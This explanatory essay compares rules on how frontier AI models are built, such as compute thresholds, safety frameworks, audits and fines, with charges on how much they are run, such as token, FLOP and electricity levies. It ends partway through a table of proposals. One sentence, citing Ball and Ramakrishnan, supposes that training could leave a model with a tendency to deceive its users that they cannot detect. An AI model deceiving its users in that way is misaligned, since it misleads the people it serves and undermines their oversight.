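# Usage-based versus design-based regulation of frontier AI systems

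## Regulating how a model is built or how much it is run

A government that wants less harm from advanced AI models can regulate how developers build them, or it can charge for or limit how much people run them. Rules about building are called design-based instruments. They include tests that a developer must carry out before release, safeguards that a model must have, and duties that begin once a developer has used a given amount of computing to build a model. These requirements are the same whether a model answers a thousand questions a day or a billion. Charges and limits on running are called usage-based instruments. Examples include a tax on each unit of text that a model processes and a cap on how many requests a customer may send in an hour.

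The rules now in force for the most advanced models mainly regulate how they are built. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act, a US executive order that has since been revoked and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that all of them attach duties to training a model and none to running it. Charges on running models exist mainly as proposals. At least one is already law, a Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

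### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, uses roughly this definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed amount of computing. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two American think tanks held on the question, distinguished models at the moving cutting edge from models above some fixed level of risk. Over time, a model can leave the first group but stay in the second. A model from 2023 is far from the cutting edge today, but if it could help somebody build a weapon then, it still can. Toner and Fist thought the moving definition was more workable for regulators.

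Developers train a model by exposing it to very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Both take computation, which is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures speed.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that training compute is often measured in FLOP, and most laws that use the term use it this way. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Its weakness, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations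 for Defining “Frontier Model”*, is that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Its reasoning models also produce tokens while working towards an answer, and these do not appear in the text the user receives. Many companies charge by the token. Their business customers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies. Each request is an API call. A provider that bills by the token must already count tokens, so that count is an obvious basis for a government charge.

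An external harm is a cost that an activity imposes on other people without compensating them, so the activity's price doesn't include it. Faivre and Cen give the example of electricity in Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Customers pay this increase even if they have never used a chatbot.

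A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, has a rate equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. If running a model for another million tokens did $2 of harm to others, the tax would be $2 per million tokens, and customers would keep running the model whenever the result was worth the price plus the $2. The tax is meant to let some harm continue, because the runs that cause it are worth more than the damage.

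Firms can treat such a tax as a fee and carry on, as critics complain. This doesn't seem to me to be an objection when the harm is modest and spread out, like strain on a power grid, because the tax is meant to let firms continue if they pay.

The complaint is strong when no price would make the harm acceptable. In both cases, the government also has to know how large the harm is, and often it can only guess.

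### Harm per unit times units

The choice between the two kinds of instrument rests on a piece of arithmetic. Take each user of a system, multiply the harm that one unit of that user's running does to others by the number of units the user runs, and add up the results:

total harm = (h₁ × u₁) + (h₂ × u₂) + … + (hₙ × uₙ)

Here u is usage intensity, the amount a user runs in a given period, and h is the average harm per unit. The unit might be a million tokens, a quantity of FLOP or a kilowatt-hour. The equation is an identity, true by the definition of an average, so it does not predict what people will do. Design-based instruments act on h, and usage-based instruments act on u.

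Suppose a software firm runs 90 million tokens a month through a model, a translator runs 10 million, and every million tokens does $2 of harm to others. Total harm is $180 plus $20, or $200 a month. If a design rule forces the developer to halve the harm to $1 per million tokens, and both customers use the model as much as before, the total falls to $90 plus $10, or $100. Suppose instead that the government does not regulate the model's design but charges a levy of $2 per million tokens, and both customers respond by halving their use. The firm's 45 million tokens then do $90 of harm and the translator's 5 million do $10, so the total is again $100.

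The totals match, but the two policies differ in who pays and who changes their behavior. Under the design rule, the developer does and pays for the engineering and testing. It will probably recover the money through its prices, but its customers have no particular reason to run the model less. Under the levy, the customers cut their use. The firm pays $90 in tax and the translator $10, and each also loses the value of the runs it cancels, though it can choose which ones to cancel. If the firm has 50 million tokens' worth of work that it hardly needs, it can drop all of that while the translator drops nothing, and the total still comes to $100. The developer gets no reward under this levy for making each token less harmful, because the charge per token stays the same.

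The party that legally owes a tax may not be the one that bears its cost. A legislature can make the developer, the cloud company or the customer liable for the levy, and the cost may then shift to others through prices. Economists call the final distribution of the cost the incidence of the tax. Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax often works by raising consumer prices, which reduces demand, so higher prices are not necessarily a sign of failure.

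The sum above treats h and u as independent, but in practice they may not be, partly because running a model more can make it more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better on many tasks when it had more computing time to work on a question. Ansari makes the same point about thresholds, writing that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses repeated attempts or longer reasoning. If so, harm per unit depends on how much the model is run, and a developer can't measure it just once in a pre-release test that uses little compute. The sum still holds as an accounting identity, but a rule aimed at h has to specify how heavily testers should run the model.

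### Usage-based and use-based

"Usage-based" here means based on how much a model is run, whereas "use-based", a term often used in American debates about AI law, means based on what the model is used for. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the standard argument as one between model-based regulation, such as California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and use-based regulation, such as a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709. A use-based rule on AI in hiring would apply to an employer who screened a single applicant but not to somebody who generated a million poems.

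A token tax depends on how much a model is run. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define it as a "usage-based surcharge" on inference, which the seller pays at the point of sale. The surcharge on a given model's tokens would be the same for a poem as for a fraudulent email. Their proposal does make one distinction that resembles purpose, since it would tax only final consumption, and a chatbot that one business supplied to another would not be taxed.

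Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a third approach, entity-based regulation, which covers large AI developers as firms. A company might fall under it once its annual spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. In the distinction between building and running, this approach belongs with or near design-based regulation, because the firm's duties concern how it develops and safeguards its systems and do not grow as customers run them more.

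A few rules count a model's users but are mostly not usage-based. The EU AI Act lists the number of users among the criteria that can place a model in the systemic-risk category, as LawAI notes, and the workshops that Toner and Fist summarised considered a similar test. In such rules, the number of users helps decide whether a developer has duties. Once those duties apply, the rules neither charge the developer for additional users nor limit their number.

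### Two meanings of "rate-based"

"Rate-based" causes a worse muddle, because people use it for instruments on opposite sides of the identity. It can mean a limit per unit of time, such as 100,000 tokens a minute for each customer. That is a rate limit, and it acts on u. It can also mean a standard for harm, or for energy, per unit of output, such as one watt-hour per thousand tokens. That is an intensity standard. It acts on h and leaves total output free: a data centre that meets the standard can run ten times as many tokens, use ten times as much electricity and still comply. The plain names, rate limit and intensity standard, avoid the confusion. (A tax rate, the amount due per unit, is something else again.)

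### The comparison with cars

Governments have faced the same choice with cars. A fuel-economy rule limits how much fuel a car uses per kilometre, while a mileage charge gives people a reason to drive less. A fuel tax affects both efficiency and distance, because drivers can pay less by buying a more efficient car or by driving less.

A design rule can also increase use. According to *From Gallons to Miles*, American fuel-economy standards don't change how far people drive the cars they already own, but they probably increase how far people drive new ones, since a more efficient car costs less to run. Something similar could happen with AI. If the developer in the invented example halved the harm per token by making the model more efficient, and cheaper tokens raised total use from 100 million to 120 million, harm would fall from $200 to $120 rather than $100.

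In principle, a government could tax the harm itself instead of choosing between regulating design and regulating use, but it would have to be able to measure that harm. *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* (Fullerton and West, 2000) examines the problem for cars, whose individual emissions could not then be measured reliably enough to tax. It looks for the best combination of taxes on petrol, engine size and vehicle age, all of which a government could observe. Tokens, FLOP and kilowatt-hours are similar stand-ins, and how good they are depends on the harm. For strain on a power grid, a levy per kilowatt-hour resembles a fuel tax, since an operator can pay less by using a more efficient model or by running the model less. The levy is a poor stand-in for fraud, because a fraudulent email takes about as much electricity to write as an honest one, so nobody gains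 a reason to make the model better at refusing to write it.

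## How standards on model design work, and what they leave free

A government that wants models to refuse to write fraudulent emails has to put duties on their developers. Four laws now impose duties on developers of the most advanced models: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None of them charges for running a model or limits how much anyone may run one.

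### Which developers the laws cover

The three American laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes the original training run and any further training by the developer, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Anyone who trains such a model has some basic duties. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

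New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments dropped the requirement that training cost at least $100 million, along with the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models derived from a larger one (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). Some summaries are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still says that New York's law has the cost minimum and a definition of catastrophe that starts at 100 people. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature) has no cost minimum, and its threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. California and Illinois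 use the same thresholds.

These laws do not cover heavy users of AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company which only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's act. Such a company could process a trillion tokens a month and have no duties under the act.

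A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But better training methods let developers use less computing to build equally capable models that can stay below the threshold.

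California's legislators tried to address both problems in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to LawAI, an early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would have included capable models that were cheap to train. The final version dropped that test and added a $100 million cost floor, which would have excluded cheap models. SB 53 has neither the performance test nor the cost floor, though its revenue test exempts small firms from the heavier duties. It requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

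### What the developer has to do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

The state laws centre on a frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, and how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model). It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. When the developer releases a new frontier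 model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Most of this is disclosure. A developer could publish its transparency report, file its incident reports, and provide the statement of ownership and contacts that New York and Illinois require without changing anything about its model. Only the duty to implement and comply with the framework concerns design, because a developer that has promised a safeguard must then use it.

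But the developer writes the framework. The statutes list topics it must cover and do not require any specific safeguard or level of risk. A developer could therefore comply with a framework that commits it to very little. It could also weaken its promises later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The EU duty to reduce systemic risk is closer to a design rule because it applies regardless of what the developer has promised.

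| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 (presumption) | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
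| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Commission may evaluate a model | No audit required | No audit required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

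### Who checks, and what a breach costs

California relies mainly on developers' reports and whistleblower protections. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of the state's law. New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and may consider asking developers for more information.

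Illinois goes further by adding independent verification, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies as the new element. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the auditor gets unredacted copies of the developer's published documents and whatever else it reasonably needs. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. Levi and colleagues confirm that the signed act includes the audit requirement. The audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company that faithfully followed a weak one could pass.

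The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a firm that only just counts as large. In all three states, this civil penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have reporting duties but don't face the fine for neglecting them. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, and a court might well treat a violation as more serious if the model is widely used, but the maximum is the same regardless of how many people used it.

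### Prescribing a safeguard or a result

Rules about how to build something come in two main forms. A design standard, in the narrow sense, prescribes the means, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance standard prescribes a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For a language model, a design standard might require a second program that screens every request about dangerous viruses, while a performance standard might require the model to refuse 99% of the dangerous requests in a government test.

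Economists usually prefer performance standards because they let firms look for the cheapest way to comply. David Besanko's *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution* (1987) showed that design standards can be better in an industry with only a few firms. Such firms tend to keep prices high by producing too little. A limit on pollution discourages them from producing more, whereas a rule about equipment leaves them freer to expand, and the extra output may be worth having.

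What a performance standard leaves free depends on the result it measures. Suppose a factory makes 200 units and emits a kilogram of pollution with each. If a rule requires a filter that removes half the pollution, the total falls to 100 kilograms, but if the factory then grows to 300 units, the total rises to 150 and the factory still complies. A ceiling of half a kilogram per unit allows the same growth. A ceiling of 100 kilograms on the whole factory allows that growth only if the factory emits less per unit. A standard that requires a model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests works like the ceiling per unit. If people send ten times as many of these requests, the model can answer ten times as many and still meet the standard.

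The frontier laws mostly fit neither form, since they require a company to plan for its risks and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer called this management-based regulation in a 2003 paper that covered food safety and industrial accidents, among other things. It suits fields where regulators don't yet know which safeguards work or how to measure the result, which describes frontier AI fairly well. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has decided how much risk is acceptable.

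### Care and the amount of activity

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes two ways drivers can prevent accidents: taking more care on each trip and making fewer trips. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for an accident only if they were careless. A careful driver therefore has no financial reason to drive less, even though careful drivers still sometimes hit people. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, so they have a reason both to take care and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

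A design rule for AI resembles the negligence rule. The invented customers from earlier run 100 million tokens a month and do $2 of harm per million. If a safeguard costing 50 cents per million tokens would cut that harm to 50 cents, requiring it makes sense, because it prevents $1.50 of harm for 50 cents. The customers pay for the safeguard through the price, but the remaining harm, $50 a month in total, falls on other people. So a customer will run another million tokens for a job worth 30 cents more than the price, even though the run does 50 cents of harm.

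The importance of this gap depends on how much harm the safeguard leaves. If it cut the harm to one cent per million tokens, the customers would impose $1 a month on others, which would hardly be worth collecting. If the best available safeguard only cut the harm from $2 to $1.80, a rule requiring it would do little, because most of the problem would lie in how much the model is run.

Courts could in principle ask whether a trip was worth making, but they generally don't. Shavell's explanation is that they would find it too hard to decide how much driving is the right amount. AI companies already count tokens, so how much a model runs is easier to observe than a driver's mileage was in 1980, but it is still just as hard to know which runs were worthwhile.

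In their laws on frontier models, the California and New York legislatures both declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A heavily used model might therefore call for more care, but the developer can sell as many tokens as it likes once it has taken that care.

### When a better design increases use

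When people run a system more because a design rule has made each run cheaper, economists call this the rebound effect. They measure it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels. In the earlier example of a more efficient model, extra use cut the saving from $100 a month to $80, so the rebound was 20%. If use had doubled, the rebound would have been 100% and the rule would have saved nothing.

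The size of the effect depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. Suppose that electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a run, and that use rises by about 1% whenever the price falls by 1%. A chip that needs half the electricity for the same work lowers the price by 5%, so use rises by about 5% and total electricity use falls by about 47%. A model that needs half as many computations for each answer saves time on expensive chips as well as electricity. If the whole price halves as a result, use doubles and total electricity use doesn't fall.

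An energy-efficiency rule could therefore produce a rebound. The frontier safety laws are unlikely to, because an audit costs about the same however often customers run the model and doesn't lower the cost of each run.

The evidence on rebound is better for cars than for AI. In *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, Small and Van Dender (2007) used data on American states from 1966 to 2001. They estimated that extra driving offset about 4.5% of the fuel saved by greater efficiency in the short run and 22% in the long run, so most of the saving remained. Their estimates were roughly half as large for the last few years, when people were richer and petrol was cheap.

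In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, a 33-fold drop in a year. Google reported that over about the same year, the number of tokens it processed each month across all its products rose about 50-fold, from 9.7 trillion to more than 480 trillion. It also reported that its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

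These figures show that electricity use can rise even when energy per prompt falls very sharply, but they don't establish that there was an enormous rebound. They cover different things: typical prompts to one app, tokens across every product, and data centres that also run video and email. More importantly, nobody knows how much people would have used Gemini if each prompt had still taken 33 times as much energy. Models also improved that year, and Google put them in front of many more people, though part of that expansion may itself have been a rebound. People who use a free service can't respond to a lower price per prompt, but a company can respond to a lower cost by, for example, putting an AI answer above ordinary search results.

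### The case for acting on developers

Even if design rules don't limit how much a model is run, there are good reasons to start with the developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems, each at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator can get to know ten companies, but not every business that uses their models.

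A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, and none of them has to understand it. The developer can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. Customers could rarely fix the fault themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect the tendency, and they may be the ones the model deceives.

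Developers can also act before any harm occurs by testing a model and holding it back from release if it fails, whereas a charge on running the model applies only once it is running. Acting early matters most for disasters that a few runs could cause.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this case but think a model is the wrong thing to define in law. Some of their objections concern the training-compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

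Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers used to spend about 99% of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%. It is also unclear whether the total should include the computing that another model used to write training examples, or the computing used in a training run that failed and had to restart. SB 53 counts later training, but its definition doesn't mention either of these cases.

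A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Their other objections would apply even if the threshold were perfect, because some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of models together, each too small for the law to cover. A rule that applies to each "new model" also has to define when a modified model counts as new, and developers modify their models all the time.

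They also object to use-based rules, because legislators would have to foresee the purposes people put AI to, and the paperwork would spread to many ordinary businesses. Their example is the Texas bill HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments whenever an AI system made a decision that could affect access to a job. A small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This objection is much weaker against a charge on how much a model is run, because the charge requires a meter reading but no account of what the model was run for. The point that users can't repair a model applies to both use-based rules and the charge.

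Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, so nobody would have to decide whether a system was a new model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and would also report major decisions that carried serious risk. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, this would be easy to spot.

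The state laws fall somewhere in between. They apply to companies that train a large model, but the heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and cover its governance and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed this kind of mixture as a sensible intermediate step. However, a revenue test and a research spending test can cover different companies. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and sold almost nothing would be covered by their sample law, but the states would not count it as large unless it had a high-revenue affiliate. Selling more tokens may bring a company over the revenue threshold sooner, but further sales after that add no duties, and they would add none under the spending test either.

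Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, whom a law about the biggest companies would miss. They think such a law would still be necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem. In SB 53, California's legislature likewise found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

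## How a charge per token, computation or kilowatt-hour works

The frontier safety laws do not limit how many tokens a developer can sell. A usage levy charges for each token, or for another unit of use such as a computation or kilowatt-hour. The payment to the government is the number of units multiplied by a rate. The main difficulty is choosing the unit and the rate.

### What to count

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who has introduced a bill to tax AI companies, argues in The American Prospect for taxing tokens because the companies already count them. But each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Irwin and colleagues point out that the same sentence can produce different counts in different models and languages. If a sentence took 20 tokens in English and 40 in Burmese, a flat charge per token would tax the Burmese speaker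 twice as much for the same message. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for model families and languages, which would make the tax fairer but much harder to run.

A government could tax FLOP instead of tokens. Irwin and colleagues consider this a serious alternative to their token tax, and possibly easier to audit, but they object that efficiency gains would reduce its revenue. If a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens and its developer halves the computation needed to produce them, a tax on FLOP would bring in half as much, even though the model still replaces as much human work as before.

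That is a good reason to prefer tokens if the tax is meant to replace lost taxes on wages. If it is meant to reduce strain on the power grid, the government should welcome the halved bill, because the developer has roughly halved the harm. The objection also applies to the token tax proposed alongside it, which would be a percentage of the price. If the developer passed on its savings by halving the price, that tax would fall by half too, whereas a fixed charge per token would stay the same.

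Electricity is easier to measure than tokens or computation because utilities already meter it. A tax on electricity also covers the training of models, which a charge on tokens sold would miss. But according to Faivre and Cen, it is much harder to separate AI from other computing when taxing electricity. They ask whether the electricity used to produce search results counts as AI use if data from those searches later helps to train a model. A tax on all data-centre electricity avoids this question, but it also applies to services such as video and email.

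A charge on the power capacity that a data centre reserves, rather than on the electricity it uses, would encourage a company to forecast its needs accurately but give it no reason to run its models less once it has reserved the power. Accurate forecasts matter because utilities build for the demand they expect, and if a data centre then uses less, other customers may end up paying for the idle equipment. Ohio's regulator already makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

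Revenue is the simplest base for the charge because companies already record it. But it leaves out free use and grows when a company raises its prices.

The table compares these bases. The third column covers a case in which a developer halves the computation and electricity used per token and cuts its prices by 30%, while customers use as many tokens as before.

| Base | How a company can owe less | Levy after the improvement | Main weakness |
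|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, fixed charge | Run fewer tokens, or cut text into larger ones | Unchanged | Token sizes differ between models and languages |
| Tokens, percentage of price | Sell fewer tokens, or charge less for them | Down 30% | Free use has no price |
| FLOP | Run less, or find methods that need less computation | Down 50% | A poor guide to the value of the work |
| Electricity | Run less, or use more efficient chips and models | Down 50% | Meters can't separate AI from other computing |
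| Reserved power capacity | Reserve less | Unchanged until the company reserves less | No reason to run less within the reservation |
| Revenue | Sell less, or charge less | Down 30% | Leaves out free use |

Irwin and colleagues rate token and FLOP taxes as equally easy to audit, but they rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a FLOP tax. The low rating seems to come more from their plan's exemption for business purchases than from anything about tokens, so a FLOP tax with the same exemption might deserve a similar rating. Their auditing rating is also optimistic, since they admit that checking token counts from outside a company is an unsolved problem.

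### A fixed charge or a percentage

Mark Cuban, the American investor, has proposed taxing large AI providers a fixed amount, less than 50 cents for every million tokens their models process, according to Head Topics' *Collecting a Tax on AI Tokens to Manage Rapidly Growing AI Infrastructure*. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, would instead add 10% to what customers pay for tokens, a rate that The AI Daily Brief notes is roughly what employers already pay in payroll taxes.

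A fixed charge per token raises the price of cheap models by a larger percentage than the price of expensive ones. A charge of 50 cents per million output tokens adds 2.5% to the price of a model that costs $20 per million, and 25% to the price of one that costs $2. Weinberg's surcharge would add 10% to both, which is $2 for the first model and 20 cents for the second.

A flat charge per token raises the price of reading by a larger percentage than the price of writing, because providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. Suppose an expensive model costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. A customer who has it read 9 million tokens and write 1 million pays $36 plus $20, or $56. A charge of 50 cents per million on all 10 million tokens would add $5, or about 9%.

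If every million tokens did the same harm regardless of model, a fixed charge per token would be right. A percentage of the price that suited one model would be wrong for a model with a different price. A percentage makes more sense when harm rises with price. Strain on the electricity grid may rise somewhat with price, since large models tend to need more computation per token and to cost more. But the price also includes the developer's profit, which doesn't strain the grid.

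A percentage levy also stops matching the harm when prices change. If competition cuts the price of a million tokens from $20 to $4 and they still cause $2 of harm, a 10% levy collects 40 cents instead of $2. A fixed levy of $2 per million tokens still matches the harm, though it rises from a tenth of the price to half.

A fixed rate is easy to misjudge when the unit is small. Mallory McMorrow, while running for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a fee on companies' AI use that The AI Daily Brief described as a fraction of a cent per token. A tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, or 50 times the price of the expensive model. Cuban's proposed 50 cents per million tokens is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

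### How much less people would run

How much a levy reduces use depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Two studies from 2025 used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies, and produced very different estimates.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues) compared the models on the service and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This probably understates how strongly customers respond to price, because expensive models are often better and so attract more use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues) added data from Microsoft's cloud and estimated a short-run elasticity slightly above one, meaning that a 10% price cut would raise use by slightly more than 10%.

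If a 10% levy raised every price by 10%, use would fall by about 0.6% based on the first figure. With an elasticity of one, it would fall by about 9%, since 1 divided by 1.1 is 0.91. At that same elasticity, a fixed charge of 50 cents would cut use of the $20 model by about 2% and use of the $2 model by 20%.

The 9% figure seems more believable, but it could be too high or too low. Customers can switch models when one becomes more expensive, but switching wouldn't help them avoid a levy on every model, so total use might fall by less than 9%. It might fall by more if customers have a year to redesign their software to need fewer tokens, because a short-run estimate wouldn't include those changes.

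If AI use doubles every year, growth would offset even a 9% fall in about seven weeks. Use would stay lower than it would have been without the levy, but it would probably still be rising.

Many people don't pay per token. A $20 monthly subscription costs the same for one question as for a thousand, so a levy gives subscribers, like free users, no direct reason to cut back. A fixed charge per token would give their provider a reason to reduce their token use, perhaps by lowering their limits or making answers shorter. A percentage tax on the subscription wouldn't, because the provider would owe the same however much its subscribers used the model.

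### Who bears the levy

Irwin and colleagues would make the AI company liable for the tax and have the cloud company that runs its model check the count and report it to the government. Faivre and Cen also consider taxing the owners of data centres, or the firms that put AI systems into use. The choice of whom to tax mainly affects how easily a government can collect the money, since whoever is taxed can pass the cost on to others through prices.

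In a competitive market, buyers bear roughly this share of a small tax:

buyers' share = s / (s + d)

Here d is the elasticity of demand, and s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which providers increase supply when the price they receive rises by 1%. Both examples below assume that d is 1. If providers can easily add computing, s might be 5. Customers then bear five-sixths of a 10% levy, so they pay about 8% more and use about 8% less computing. If data centres are full and new ones take years to build, s might be 0.2. Customers then bear only a sixth of the levy, so prices rise and use falls by less than 2% each.

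So a levy would do little to reduce harm during a shortage of computing capacity, because providers would still sell almost everything their machines could produce and would absorb most of the tax themselves. It would have a larger effect later if lower returns led companies to build fewer data centres.

A handful of companies sell the most advanced models, so a formula for competitive markets is only a rough guide. Irwin and colleagues worry that if customers bear most of the tax, higher prices could shut out people who can only just afford AI. They want economists to model this before any government sets a rate.

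### What people have proposed

Apart from Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity, most charges on running AI are still suggestions, drafts or bills in committee.

Three of the federal plans would tax data centres. As Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has introduced H.R. 10102, which would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave the same figure for the electricity used by all American data centres in 2023, so her estimate seems to leave out growth since then.

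Senator Ron Wyden would tax data-centre operators on their gross receipts and withdraw several of their tax breaks. He will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Akin thinks Congress is more likely to withdraw the tax breaks than to pass the whole package. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on data centres' energy use, with larger centres paying more, according to Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*.

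Others would tax revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, with the government redistributing the money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called this a "reasonable solution to the problem" while admitting that it was against his own economic interest. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue with rates that rise.

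The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank close to the prime minister's team, has proposed an international token tax. Ben Ansell, the Oxford professor who wrote its report, sees this as a long-term change that would probably need other countries to join, according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026).

| Proposal | Base and rate | What the money is for | Stage reached in 2026 |
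|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban | Tokens that large providers process; under 50 cents per million | National debt or affected workers | Suggestion |
| Weinberg | Token charges; 10% | Displaced workers | Suggestion |
| Amodei | Revenue from model use; 3% | Redistribution | Suggestion |
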